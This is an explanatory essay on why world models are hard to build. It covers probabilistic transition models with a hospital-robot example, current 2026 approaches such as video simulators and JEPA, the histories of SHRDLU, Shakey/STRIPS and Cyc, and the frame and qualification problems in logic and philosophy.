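# Why world models are hard to build: lessons from AI, human-computer interaction and human factors research

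## What is a world model, and when is one accurate enough?

A world model is an internal representation of an environment that a system uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. The system may be a robot, a program that drives a car or, according to one influential theory of thinking, a person. Engineers want world models because predicting the result of an action usually takes fewer resources than trying it. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to build accurate models in artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and human factors (the study of how people perform when operating equipment such as aircraft and industrial plants).

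In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Craik (1943) suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on it before acting. Craik divided prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. An engineer who designs a bridge on paper, for example, goes through all three steps.

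Kelvin's tide predictor, a Victorian machine of pulleys and levers, adds oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the tide. It looks nothing like the sea, but Craik counts it as a model because its parts stand in the same relations as the parts of the process, at least "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". Models offer "cheapness, speed, and convenience". For example, the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a small hull in a tank. Craik also accepted that a model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it models. It may have properties that the original lacks, or lack properties that the original has.

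### The parts of a world model

Today's technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, describes the underlying loop. An agent acts, the action affects the state of the world, and the agent receives observations that inform its next action.

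For example, a delivery robot might work in a hospital corridor with five stretches, numbered 1 to 5. People open and close a door between stretches 3 and 4. The robot starts in stretch 1 with a parcel for stretch 5.

The *state* is the set of facts the model tracks at one moment. Here those are the robot's position and whether the door is open, which makes ten possible states. The *actions* are "forward" and "wait". The *transition* is the rule that takes the current state and an action to the next state. Because people use the door unpredictably, the rule has to give the probability of each next state given the current state and the action, which researchers write as p(next state | state, action). Suppose that in any one step an open door closes with probability 0.2 and a closed door opens with probability 0.1. The model then contains four entries for a robot that is in stretch 3 and tries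 to go forward.

| State now | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in 3, door open | Robot in 4, door open | 0.8 |
| Robot in 3, door open | Robot in 4, door closed | 0.2 |
| Robot in 3, door closed | Robot in 3, door open | 0.1 |
| Robot in 3, door closed | Robot in 3, door closed | 0.9 |

An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, and it may be wrong. Say the door is glass, and the camera misreads it one time in ten. A *rollout* is a chain of predictions in which each predicted state is the input to the next. For three actions its probability is a product of single transitions:

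p(s₁, s₂, s₃ | s₀, a₁, a₂, a₃) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₃)

The word "state" has two uses, which causes confusion. World Labs uses it to mean a complete description of what is happening, with every object, position and velocity, which no agent inside the world ever observes directly. It can also mean what a model holds internally, which for the robot is two facts. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, uses different letters for the environment's hidden state and the model's internal state. It also uses different letters for the environment's true transition rule and the rule that a program has learned.

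### Four separate tasks

The designer has to choose what the model represents. The two facts above leave out whether the door is locked. Craik warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it stands for two distinct types of thing. Here, "closed" covers both a door that somebody will open in a minute and a door that the caretaker has locked for the night, and a single probability of opening is wrong for both. Adding "locked" to the state fixes this case, but each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Twenty of them turn ten states into about ten million, so the designer has to leave nearly everything out. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that researchers still disagree about what a world model should represent and how faithfully.

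A model can include the right variables and still have the wrong values for them. An engineer who watches the door on a quiet Sunday will conclude that it rarely moves, and a robot that relies on the resulting model will be wrong about the door on Monday.

Even when a model has the right variables and the right numbers, the program has to update it as time passes and observations arrive. Suppose the door is certainly open when the robot leaves stretch 1. One step later, the transition rule gives a probability of 0.8 that it is still open. Then the camera reports "closed". Either the door is open and the camera has misread it (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or the door has closed and the camera is right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The probability that the door is open drops to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, but a program that skipped this calculation would go on planning with 0.8.

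In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, the Berkeley computer scientist Angjoo Kanazawa said that building a language-and-vision system that updates its understanding from streaming input is "a big open problem." A model's rule for predicting changes can go out of date, as can its estimate of the current state. If a technician fits a spring that pulls the door shut, the camera will keep correcting the model's estimate of where the door is now, but the figure of 0.2 will stay wrong. Chu and colleagues therefore treat revising the model itself when its predictions fail as a separate capability.

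The last task is to run the model forward. If the door is open now, the probability that it will be open is 0.8 after one step, 0.66 after two, 0.56 after three and 0.35 after ten. The probability approaches one third, the share of time the door is open in the long run, so an old sighting eventually provides almost no information. This loss of information is correct because the rule in the example is exact. With an estimated rule, errors in each prediction also affect the next, which researchers call compounding error.

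According to Chu and colleagues, a usable rollout must stay coherent over the length of the plan, change in a sensible direction when the actions change, and obey the laws of its domain, so that no robot passes through a closed door. A model can meet any one of these conditions and fail another. Planners commonly limit the effect of these failures by replanning. The university lecture *A talk on world models* describes a routine in which the agent plans several steps, executes one, observes again and makes a new plan.

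### Models of places and models of people

A nurse who notices the robot may hold the door for it. To predict that, the program needs a *user model*, a representation of a person's knowledge, goals, habits or likely actions. The same notation works, with the nurse's intention as part of the state, but modelling a person is harder for two reasons. No sensor measures an intention, so the program has to infer it from behaviour. People, unlike the tides that Kelvin's machine predicted, also react to the machine that is modelling them. Chu and colleagues call social transitions "reflexive", meaning that people's beliefs about a situation change the situation. Once the staff learn that the robot always waits, they may stop holding the door, and the figures an engineer measured before the robot arrived would no longer apply.

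Models of either kind can be written by a person or learned from data. An engineer can write down that a closed door opens one time in ten. Researchers wrote whole systems this way, including SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about toy blocks, and Cyc, a later project to write down common sense. A program can instead learn the rule by counting how often the door opened or, in larger systems, by adjusting millions of numbers in a neural network until its predictions match the recorded data.

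A written rule needs no recordings, and anyone can inspect it, but writing rules takes skilled labour. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, notes how much specialist work goes into modelling a single factory, hospital or city district. A learned model can pick up regularities that nobody thought to write down, provided the recordings contain them. Video is plentiful, but records that pair an action with its outcome are scarce, because somebody has to operate a machine to produce them. Some developers combine the two approaches. *世界模型* (科技日报, 2026), an overview in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes Fysiverse, a system released by a Shanghai team in July 2026, in which a physics engine calculates what will happen and a generative model then draws it.

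### Accurate enough for what?

Chu and colleagues measure a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it makes possible rather than the accuracy of its predictions. The corridor example shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose the robot can also reach stretch 5 by a detour that takes nine steps and has no door, and that it must commit to one route at the start. The corridor takes four steps plus any wait, and a closed door takes ten steps on average to open (1 ÷ 0.1). If c is the probability of finding the door closed on arrival, the corridor takes 4 + 10c steps on average, so it is faster than the detour only when c is below 0.5. With no recent sighting of the door, c is about 0.67. The corridor then takes 10.7 steps on average, so the robot should take the detour.

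The robot could make this choice with either of two models. One generates video of the corridor and gets the floor, walls and lighting right in nearly every pixel, but it always shows the door open because most of its training clips did. The other contains only the fact that the door is closed two times in three. This crude model leads to the right decision, while the video model sends the robot the slower way, even though it predicts far more about the corridor.

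A cruder model can lead to better choices even when both models deal only with the door. Suppose one model pools a log of 60 separate visits into a single rate, while a finer one divides the day into twenty periods and estimates a rate for each from three visits. If the door in fact behaves the same all day, the pooled estimate falls on the wrong side of 0.5 in fewer than one in a hundred logs. The finer model fits the log more closely, but it gives the wrong route in about a quarter of its periods, because two chance sightings of an open door in three visits are enough to put an estimate on the wrong side of 0.5. If the door's behaviour does vary with the hour, the finer model will lead to better choices, but only once the log is long enough.

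A more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better choice either. If the true value of c is 0.67, a model that puts it at 0.95 still leads to the right choice, the detour, while a model that puts it at 0.49 is closer but leads to the corridor. If the detour is lengthened to eleven steps, the threshold rises to 0.7, the corridor becomes the right choice, and only the second model leads to it. A model is therefore accurate enough when its remaining errors don't change the decision, or change it only where the options are about equally good. Nobody can judge that without knowing what choice the model has to support.

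Zhang and colleagues conclude that a world model should be tested for its intended use. Concept art only needs to look convincing, while a simulator for infrastructure planning needs correct geometry and physics. They also warn that if a model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast. The vehicle will still score well if engineers test it in the same model.

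### What people mean by the term in 2026

The best-known advocate of world models is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he says that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", and that the term is fast becoming a buzzword. In his Brown University lecture *World Models* (2026), LeCun defines the term more strictly, as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation that omits most of the detail. He adds that world models should not be world simulators, digital twins or video generators, among other things.

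In the World Labs essay, Fei-Fei Li calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". She sorts the systems called world models by their output. Renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce states that software can compute with, and planners produce actions. Li regards simulation as the most consequential of the three, but LeCun's list rules out world simulators altogether, so the two disagree about more than vocabulary.

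Much of the current use of the term "world model" refers to three kinds of product. *Scene generators* such as World Labs' Marble turn text or pictures into a three-dimensional space that a user can explore. Marble also exports collision meshes, the solid surfaces that a physics engine needs, so it could supply the corridor's walls and the position of its door, but not the habits of the people who use the door. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), a review for the French data protection authority, describes such scenes as static. The products are changing quickly, though, and World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists the release of a successor, Atlas, in November 2026.

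*Video simulators* such as Google DeepMind's Genie generate the view frame by frame in response to a user's input. One could show the robot approaching the door. Their weak point has been persistence. Zhang and colleagues note that the worlds of Genie 3, at its release in 2025, stayed consistent for only a few minutes before objects began to shift or vanish. DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026. Video simulators respond to actions, unlike ordinary video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Chatellier excludes ordinary generators because a finished clip cannot show what would have happened after a different action. In the notation above, they lack the "action" in p(next state | state, action).

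*Latent predictors* compress observations into a set of internal numbers and predict how those numbers will change, without producing a picture. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is one such design, and AMI Labs describes its aim as learning representations that ignore unpredictable details. For the robot, that would mean keeping the door and dropping the reflections in the glass. LeCun makes a general case for the cruder model, arguing that detailed predictions work over short spans and less detailed ones can stay accurate over longer spans. AMI Labs has some evidence for combining the two in layers. In October 2026, according to 科技日报, its layered model H-JEPA raised the success rate of planning in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%. However, a maze is far more predictable than a hospital, and the result does not show how much of the gain came from dropping detail and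 how much from planning at several levels.

Some researchers doubt that the term "world model" has a definite meaning. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks it has come to stand for whatever present AI systems lack, and that nobody has established which parts of the world such a model should cover (reported in 蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*).

The same confusion affects testing, because a picture, a mesh and a list of internal numbers can't be scored on the same measure. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public benchmarks for robotics, driving, drones and world models and found them fragmented, with some developers evaluating their own systems, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). The academy published its own evaluation system on 24 November 2026. In July, Zhang and colleagues had concluded that no existing benchmark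 was adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use, and they recommended that regulators keep requiring field tests until better methods exist.

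## What happened when researchers wrote the world down by hand?

Between the late 1960s and the 2010s, researchers wrote world models by hand for a simulated table of toy blocks, a few real rooms and everyday life as a whole. The models of the table and the rooms did roughly what their designers wanted. The model of everyday life took about 2,000 person-years and never reached its goal.

### SHRDLU

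Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970, according to his own page about the program, *SHRDLU*. Users typed English sentences on a teletype, and a screen showed a simulated robot's world of coloured cubes, pyramids and boxes on a flat surface. Winograd told Vendelø (2002), in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, that others in the laboratory were building real arms that moved blocks, but his own work never had one. He wanted a concrete subject, but airline reservations bored him, and he doubted the view of Marvin Minsky, one of the laboratory's leaders, that children's stories would be simple.

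The model consisted of a database of plain facts and a set of procedures that held the rest of the program's knowledge. The database recorded, for instance, that B1 is a block, is red, stands at certain coordinates and supports B2. The procedure for grasping a block, for example, checked whether anything stood on top of it and, if so, called another procedure to find room for the obstacle elsewhere. After each move, the program replaced the facts that had changed. It also kept a list of its actions and the goals behind them.

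This was enough to answer questions about where things were, what was possible (whether a pyramid can support a block, for example) and what SHRDLU had done. If a user asked why it had moved a block, SHRDLU looked up the goal the move had served. Users could also teach it words. After a user typed that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program could build one.

The picture on SHRDLU's screen was drawn from its database, so the program never had to estimate the state of its world, and its model of the blocks couldn't be wrong. The hospital robot, by contrast, relies on a camera that can misread a glass door.

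The model was also hard to extend. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1986 essay on why AI programs stayed narrow, McCarthy observed that a small addition to the idea behind a program often forces a complete rewrite, starting with the data structures. SHRDLU's procedures relied on every toy block staying where the hand puts it and keeping its shape. If a programmer adds a ball, every procedure that puts something down has to allow for rolling. With string or water, coordinates and a "supports" relation no longer describe the situation.

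Winograd left AI for human-computer interaction, and by 2000 he rejected the assumption that human intelligence resembles symbolic programs. He told Vendelø that he still thought the mind was a mechanical system, but he did not believe that thinking about a dog activates "some kind of computer-like symbol" for a dog. He gave speech recognition as an example. When he was a student, people argued over whether a computer needed full logical understanding to follow speech, but by 2000 dictation programs were up to 90% accurate without any. He correctly expected statistics and heavy computation to produce more successes of that kind. He also expected the basic science of intelligence to come from biology rather than from more work on computers, but the language models of the 2020s are evidence against that.

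### Shakey and STRIPS

Shakey was a physical robot, so its model of the world could be wrong. SRI, a research institute in California, ran the project from 1966 to 1972. In *Shakey the Robot*, Nilsson (1984) credits the robot with "a limited ability to perceive and model its environment", which it used to plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects.

Its planning program, STRIPS, searched through what Fikes and Nilsson (1971) already called "world models". Each model was a set of formulas, such as AT(Box1, B), written in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. The programmers described every action with three lists: the *preconditions*, which are the facts that must hold before the action; the *delete list*, which contains the facts the action makes false; and the *add list*, which contains the facts it makes true.

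The preconditions of the action "push a box from x to y" are that the robot and the box are both at x. Its delete list contains those two facts, and its add list puts both the robot and the box at y. If the robot was at A, Box 1 was at B, and the goal was to have Box 1 at C, STRIPS searched for an action whose add list could supply the missing fact and found "push Box 1 from B to C". The box was already at B but the robot was not, so getting the robot to B became a new goal, which "go from A to B" achieved.

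| | At the start | After "go from A to B" | After "push Box 1 from B to C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | A | B | C |
| Box 1 | B | B | C |
| Box 2 | D | D | D |
| Door | open | open | open |

Box 2 and the door are on none of the lists, so STRIPS carried them over unchanged. This convention meant that programmers didn't have to write out everything each action leaves unchanged, which is part of the frame problem. It works only if the lists are complete. If a parcel is lying on Box 1, the push moves the parcel too, but the parcel's location in the model will stay at B unless someone has written a rule for it.

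Wheels slip and boxes stick, so the robot needed a way to cope when its model did not match the room. A second program, PLANEX, supervised each plan as the robot carried it out. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) stored the plan in a triangular table that showed, for every point in the sequence, which facts the rest of the plan depended on. According to the Williams College lecture notes *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, PLANEX tracked the current state and compared it with the preconditions of the later steps. It then resumed from the latest point at which the remaining steps would still work.

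In the example, if the robot stopped short of B, PLANEX would repeat "go". If the robot was at B with the box, PLANEX would skip to "push", and if Box 1 was already at C, it would do nothing. If the box turned up somewhere else, no part of the plan would fit, and STRIPS would have to make a new one. The routines that drove the robot corrected its path to a limited extent as it moved, so smaller errors didn't require a new plan.

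This was an early version of the cycle of acting, observing and replanning that engineers still use. However, PLANEX compared the plan with the model rather than the room. It could react to a misplaced box only after the sensors had corrected the model, and they could correct only the kinds of fact that the programmers had provided for. SRI limited these kinds of fact by furnishing the rooms with simple objects. SRI's *Final Report* lists the model's axioms in a single table.

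By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had concluded that robots worked better without explicit models. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the models were far too small.

### Cyc

In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat recalled that around 1983 nearly every subfield of AI was "hitting the same brick wall", the lack of common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc at MCC, an industry research consortium in Texas, to write that common sense down.

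*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) makes the case for writing world knowledge by hand. In a sentence saying that police arrested demonstrators because "they" feared violence, "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Readers can tell because they know about police and demonstrators, and Lenat held that word statistics could not settle it. On this view, a program needs such knowledge before it can read, so it can't acquire it by reading. Lenat planned to "prime the pump" with about a million hand-written axioms, after which the program would learn from text, beginning in the mid-1990s. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd started the project "knowing we had little chance of success".

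Cyc's staff wrote down facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them. Among Lenat's examples are that nobody eats while asleep, and that you can normally see other people's noses but not their hearts. Another example is that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even for simple sentences, the staff had to decide what to treat as an object. A formula that links John, Mary and a book can record that John gave Mary the book, but it has no place for the date. The staff therefore treated the giving itself as an object, to which they could attach a giver, a receiver, a time and any other detail.

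One general rule could replace many specific ones. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, which make roughly a million ordered pairs. The staff wrote one rule that occupations are normally unconnected, plus about a thousand rules for the exceptions, such as "surgeons are doctors". This saved them from writing a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

Most such statements have exceptions. For example, nobody can see a nose in the dark, and a surgeon can see a heart. At first the team removed as much context as possible from each statement and put all the statements into one pool. Later they assigned each statement to one or more *contexts*, such as total darkness, a camping trip or a story with vampires. Statements in different contexts could then contradict each other without causing problems, but anyone who moved a statement to another context had to carry over its assumptions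 too.

The team also gave up numerical probabilities, which had become unmanageable with dozens of people inventing figures like 0.99982 for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treated each statement as true by default and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion.

By 1995 the Cyc project had used 100 person-years of labour and contained about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms. *Cyc*, Liu's history and obituary of the project, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, so it took twice his minimum effort and 120 times his minimum number of rules.

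### The forecasts and the customers

Lenat published forecasts throughout. The table draws on those that Liu collected.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The team encodes 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, with 150 person-years of work | The team dropped the articles in favour of what they leave unsaid |
| About 1990 | At about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995, Cyc learns more readily by reading than from its staff | In 1995 it had a million hand-entered axioms, and the staff were still typing |
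| 1995 | Cyc learns by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2005 Lenat thought widespread use could take another two decades |
| 2001 | With help from the public, 100 million assertions by 2007 and all of humanity's knowledge by 2011 | About 30 million by 2022 |

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. Cyc was still not learning on its own from written text.

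It did earn money. Lenat turned the project into a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. In MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), he reported that about half its revenue since 1996 had come from US government agencies. Much of the rest came from companies that wanted to search several databases with one query. The firm had 54 employees and no debt, but Lenat admitted that perhaps only half the funding went to work that moved the project in the direction it needed to go.

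Customers bought specialised systems. Cycorp built US intelligence a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks. Users typed a question, picked the formal fragments that matched their meaning, and got an answer with the reasoning behind it. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn doctors' questions about heart patients into database queries. Lucid, a firm set up to sell Cyc, used it to look for insider dealing. In one case the system picked out two people because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other, and Cyc already contained the rule that people who sit together know each other.

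### Why Cyc fell short

The volume of common sense doesn't explain Cyc's difficulties well. The original plan called for a million axioms before learning could take over, and by about 1990 the figure had risen to ten million. Cyc passed both, and its staff still had to enter knowledge by hand. The totals also overstate the project's progress. Cycorp estimated that a rule took 80 minutes to write and test. At that rate, 30 million rules would take about 20,000 person-years, ten times what the project took, so most entries must have been far simpler than a carefully tested rule. Liu calculates that the cost per entry fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015, and suspects that customers' business rules were easier to encode than common sense.

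Adding more statements did slow reasoning, because the program had more combinations to try. Cycorp wrote over a thousand special-purpose reasoning programs to get around this. By 2007 its engineers had found that the system ran faster with the general-purpose reasoning program switched off.

Contexts dealt with contradictions, but they were hard to choose between. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels down a hierarchy. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, whom Liu quotes, reported that year that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right one. A statement put in the wrong context is either unavailable where a program needs it or available where it is false.

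Brittleness is a different fault, because it appears even when every statement is true and in its proper place. The staff had told Cyc that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid. The program concluded that a melted bronze statue is still a statue, because nobody had added that a statue depends on its shape. In about 1991 it inferred that everyone in the world was a friend of Lenat's, because everyone in its knowledge base was. Years later, during work on a possible attack on the Hoover Dam, it suggested that al-Qaeda could train a thousand dolphins to carry explosives. In such cases a person has to notice the absurdity and supply the missing rule. A program that reads unsupervised has to catch such errors itself, which probably explains better than the amount of knowledge required why reading never replaced entry by hand.

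Cyc also took work to maintain. The first version of its language was awkward for statements as ordinary as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", so around 1990 the team adopted a richer one and re-entered the contents by hand. From 2001 Cycorp gave away part of the system as OpenCyc, which it planned to keep about two years behind the full version. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying that the copies had diverged and confused their users.

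### The case for Cyc

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", according to *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was kinder, writing in a tribute reproduced in PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had shown "at least part of the way".

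The best evidence for the defence comes from the Cleveland Clinic. Lenat said in 2019 that the work there had required 120,000 new assertions, but 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system. If so, the general knowledge was useful. The figure is Lenat's own, though, and it doesn't show that a conventional database would have done worse. Liu finds that all the known commercial uses relied on standard methods and were much like services that Oracle and IBM sell. Cycorp still markets products for hospitals and supply chains.

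Defenders can also say that Cyc never had a fair test. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to the use of logic in AI, noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. The following year Davis suggested that Cycorp choose a task on which Cyc did especially well. Without a fair test, Domingos's verdict is less secure than it sounds, but Cycorp was largely responsible for the lack of one. The company published little, kept the full system closed and took most of its documentation offline around 2015.

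Before his death in 2023, Lenat argued that combining Cyc with large language models would make the models more trustworthy, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. The 1984 plan was to use hand-written knowledge to build a machine that could read, but in the later proposal a model trained on text would do the reading and Cyc would help keep it reliable.

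## Why can nobody list in advance what will matter?

Cyc's staff kept discovering that they had left something out when the system reached absurd conclusions. Logicians had encountered a narrower, precisely defined version of this problem in 1969, and they eventually solved it. Philosophers argued that it was part of a larger problem that no list of facts could solve.

### The frame problem in logic

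In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove, in formal logic, that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed because their axioms stated what looking up a number achieves, but did not imply that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They had to add that as a separate premise, and they realised that any combination of an action and a fact might need such a premise. They called this the frame problem.

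Suppose the hospital robot has 20 actions, its model tracks 100 facts, and each action changes two of them. There are 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs of an action and a fact, and the action changes the fact in only 40 of them. The programmer therefore has to write 1,960 statements of what stays the same, such as that opening a door does not empty the battery. With twice as many actions and facts, the number rises to 7,920.

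Deduction fails without these statements, even though they seem unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a survey by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, gives the example of a red object in a house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. On their own, the rules for painting and moving imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

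STRIPS avoided the work by assuming that any fact an action didn't list as changed stayed the same. Logicians wanted to state that assumption within the logic, so that a program could prove its conclusions. Ordinary logic can't express it, because the assumption has exceptions that nobody can list, and learning of one by adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Around 1980 several researchers therefore designed logics in which a program could draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it later. McCarthy's version counts a fact that stops being true as an "abnormality", and rules out an account of events if another account avoids some of its abnormalities without adding new ones.

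Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a story with three events, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Under the axioms, a shot from a loaded gun kills and everything else persists by default, but two different versions of the story are consistent with these rules.

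| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended story | loaded, alive | loaded, alive | dead | "Alive" ends with the shot |
| Unwanted story | loaded, alive | unloaded, alive | alive | "Loaded" ends during the wait |

Each story contains one abnormality, and the two abnormalities differ, so the rule accepts both stories. It therefore implies only that the person ends up alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other default logics. A further rule, that abnormalities should come as late as possible, selects the intended story, but they pointed out that this rule would give the wrong answer if several years passed before the shot. Their deeper complaint was that the logician has to know the right answer first and then look for a rule that produces it.

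In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter published a solution that needs no defaults. It gives each fact one statement, a *successor-state axiom*, which has this form:

A fact is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false.

Under this rule, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action is "load", or the gun was already loaded and the action is not "unload". Waiting is not "unload", so the gun stays loaded and the person dies. The hospital robot needs 100 such statements, which together cover the 40 changes, and nobody has to write out the 1,960 cases where an action leaves a fact unchanged.

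The words "if and only if" commit the programmer to having listed every action that can change the fact. That is reasonable for a simulated table of blocks, but in a hospital a visitor may wedge the door open with a chair, an action the programmer may not have listed. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, a paper on a related method, identifies the same problem as that method's ultimate limit, since there is no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which facts. The paper suggests that probabilities may help.

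Shorter axioms do not necessarily reduce computation either. Thielscher (1998), in *Towards State Update Axioms*, calls Reiter's axioms an optimal solution only for writing the knowledge down. A program that uses them to carry 100 facts through a ten-step plan makes 1,000 inferences, of which at most 20 concern a change. Most programs avoid this by working as STRIPS did. With such methods available, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

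### Dennett's three robots

Dennett's 1984 philosophical essay *Cognitive Wheels* describes a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew that, but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

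An engineer could repair R1 with a rule that whatever rests on a moving object moves with it. The second robot deduces consequences in no useful order, and a sensible program would check only the facts on which its goal depends. This works in a room with a dozen facts, but in a larger world the program first has to identify the relevant facts, which change with the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard.

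Dennett estimates that a person knows trillions of things, including that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. A program that checked a million facts a second would need more than eleven days to check one trillion, and would have to start again after the next action. More accurate knowledge would not help. Dennett imagines that the second robot knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the moving wagon. The robot still has to find that figure among all the others before the bomb explodes.

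Some philosophers think this is a different problem that has taken the frame problem's name. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem. That is fair as a point about logic, since Reiter's axioms would not help the third robot. Dennett argues that if solving the narrow problem only moves the difficulty elsewhere, the name should refer to that difficulty. When AI researchers call the frame problem solved, they mean the narrow one.

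According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew McDermott, who co-authored the shooting problem, replied more practically that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. Dennett accepts that people plan sloppily and get by on remembered knowledge and frequent checks, much as Shakey did when it ran errands using PLANEX. A robot therefore needs only to be about as good as a person at noticing what matters. This is a much lower standard, but we would still need to work out how to meet it.

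### The qualification problem

It is also impossible to list, before an action, every condition that must hold for it to work. This is the *qualification problem*. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes gave seven reasons why looking up a number and dialling it might not lead to a conversation, including a page torn out of the phone book and a fault on the line, and noted that more could always be added.

Dennett quotes McCarthy's later illustration, a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests walking to a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't mention but doesn't rule out. If the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When told the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat may leak.

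Default logics handle part of this problem. A program can assume the boat is sound and drop the plan when told of a leak. But this works only if somebody has written a rule that connects leaks with crossing rivers. Without that rule, the program can store "the boat leaks" and carry on with the plan. Cyc's conclusion about the melted statue was a mistake of this kind.

### Can any belief bear on any other?

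The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that relevance is hard to compute because thinking can draw on anything a person knows. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) contrasts thinking with reflexes and perception. You blink when a friend's finger comes near your eye, even if you are sure the friend would never hurt you. Two lines that look unequal in a visual illusion still look unequal after you measure them and find them equal. Perception is manageable to compute because it uses only a restricted store of information. Fodor compares thinking, which has no such restriction, to science, where evidence from one field can overturn a belief in another.

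Pinker, a critic of Fodor, gives a good example in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005). A change in the physics of radioactive decay would alter the dates of cave paintings, which would change beliefs about how old and how universal art is, and so perhaps the definition of art. Nobody listing in advance the facts relevant to art would have included nuclear physics. Fodor concluded in 1983 that there were "no computational formalisms" for bringing a whole system of beliefs to bear on one decision. Pinker quotes Fodor's later advice to do nothing about the problem and wait for a good idea.

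Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so that flicking the switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The example shows that whether the assumption holds depends on which facts are used to describe the world. Each of the robot's actions changes only two facts out of 100 because a designer chose facts that mostly stay the same.

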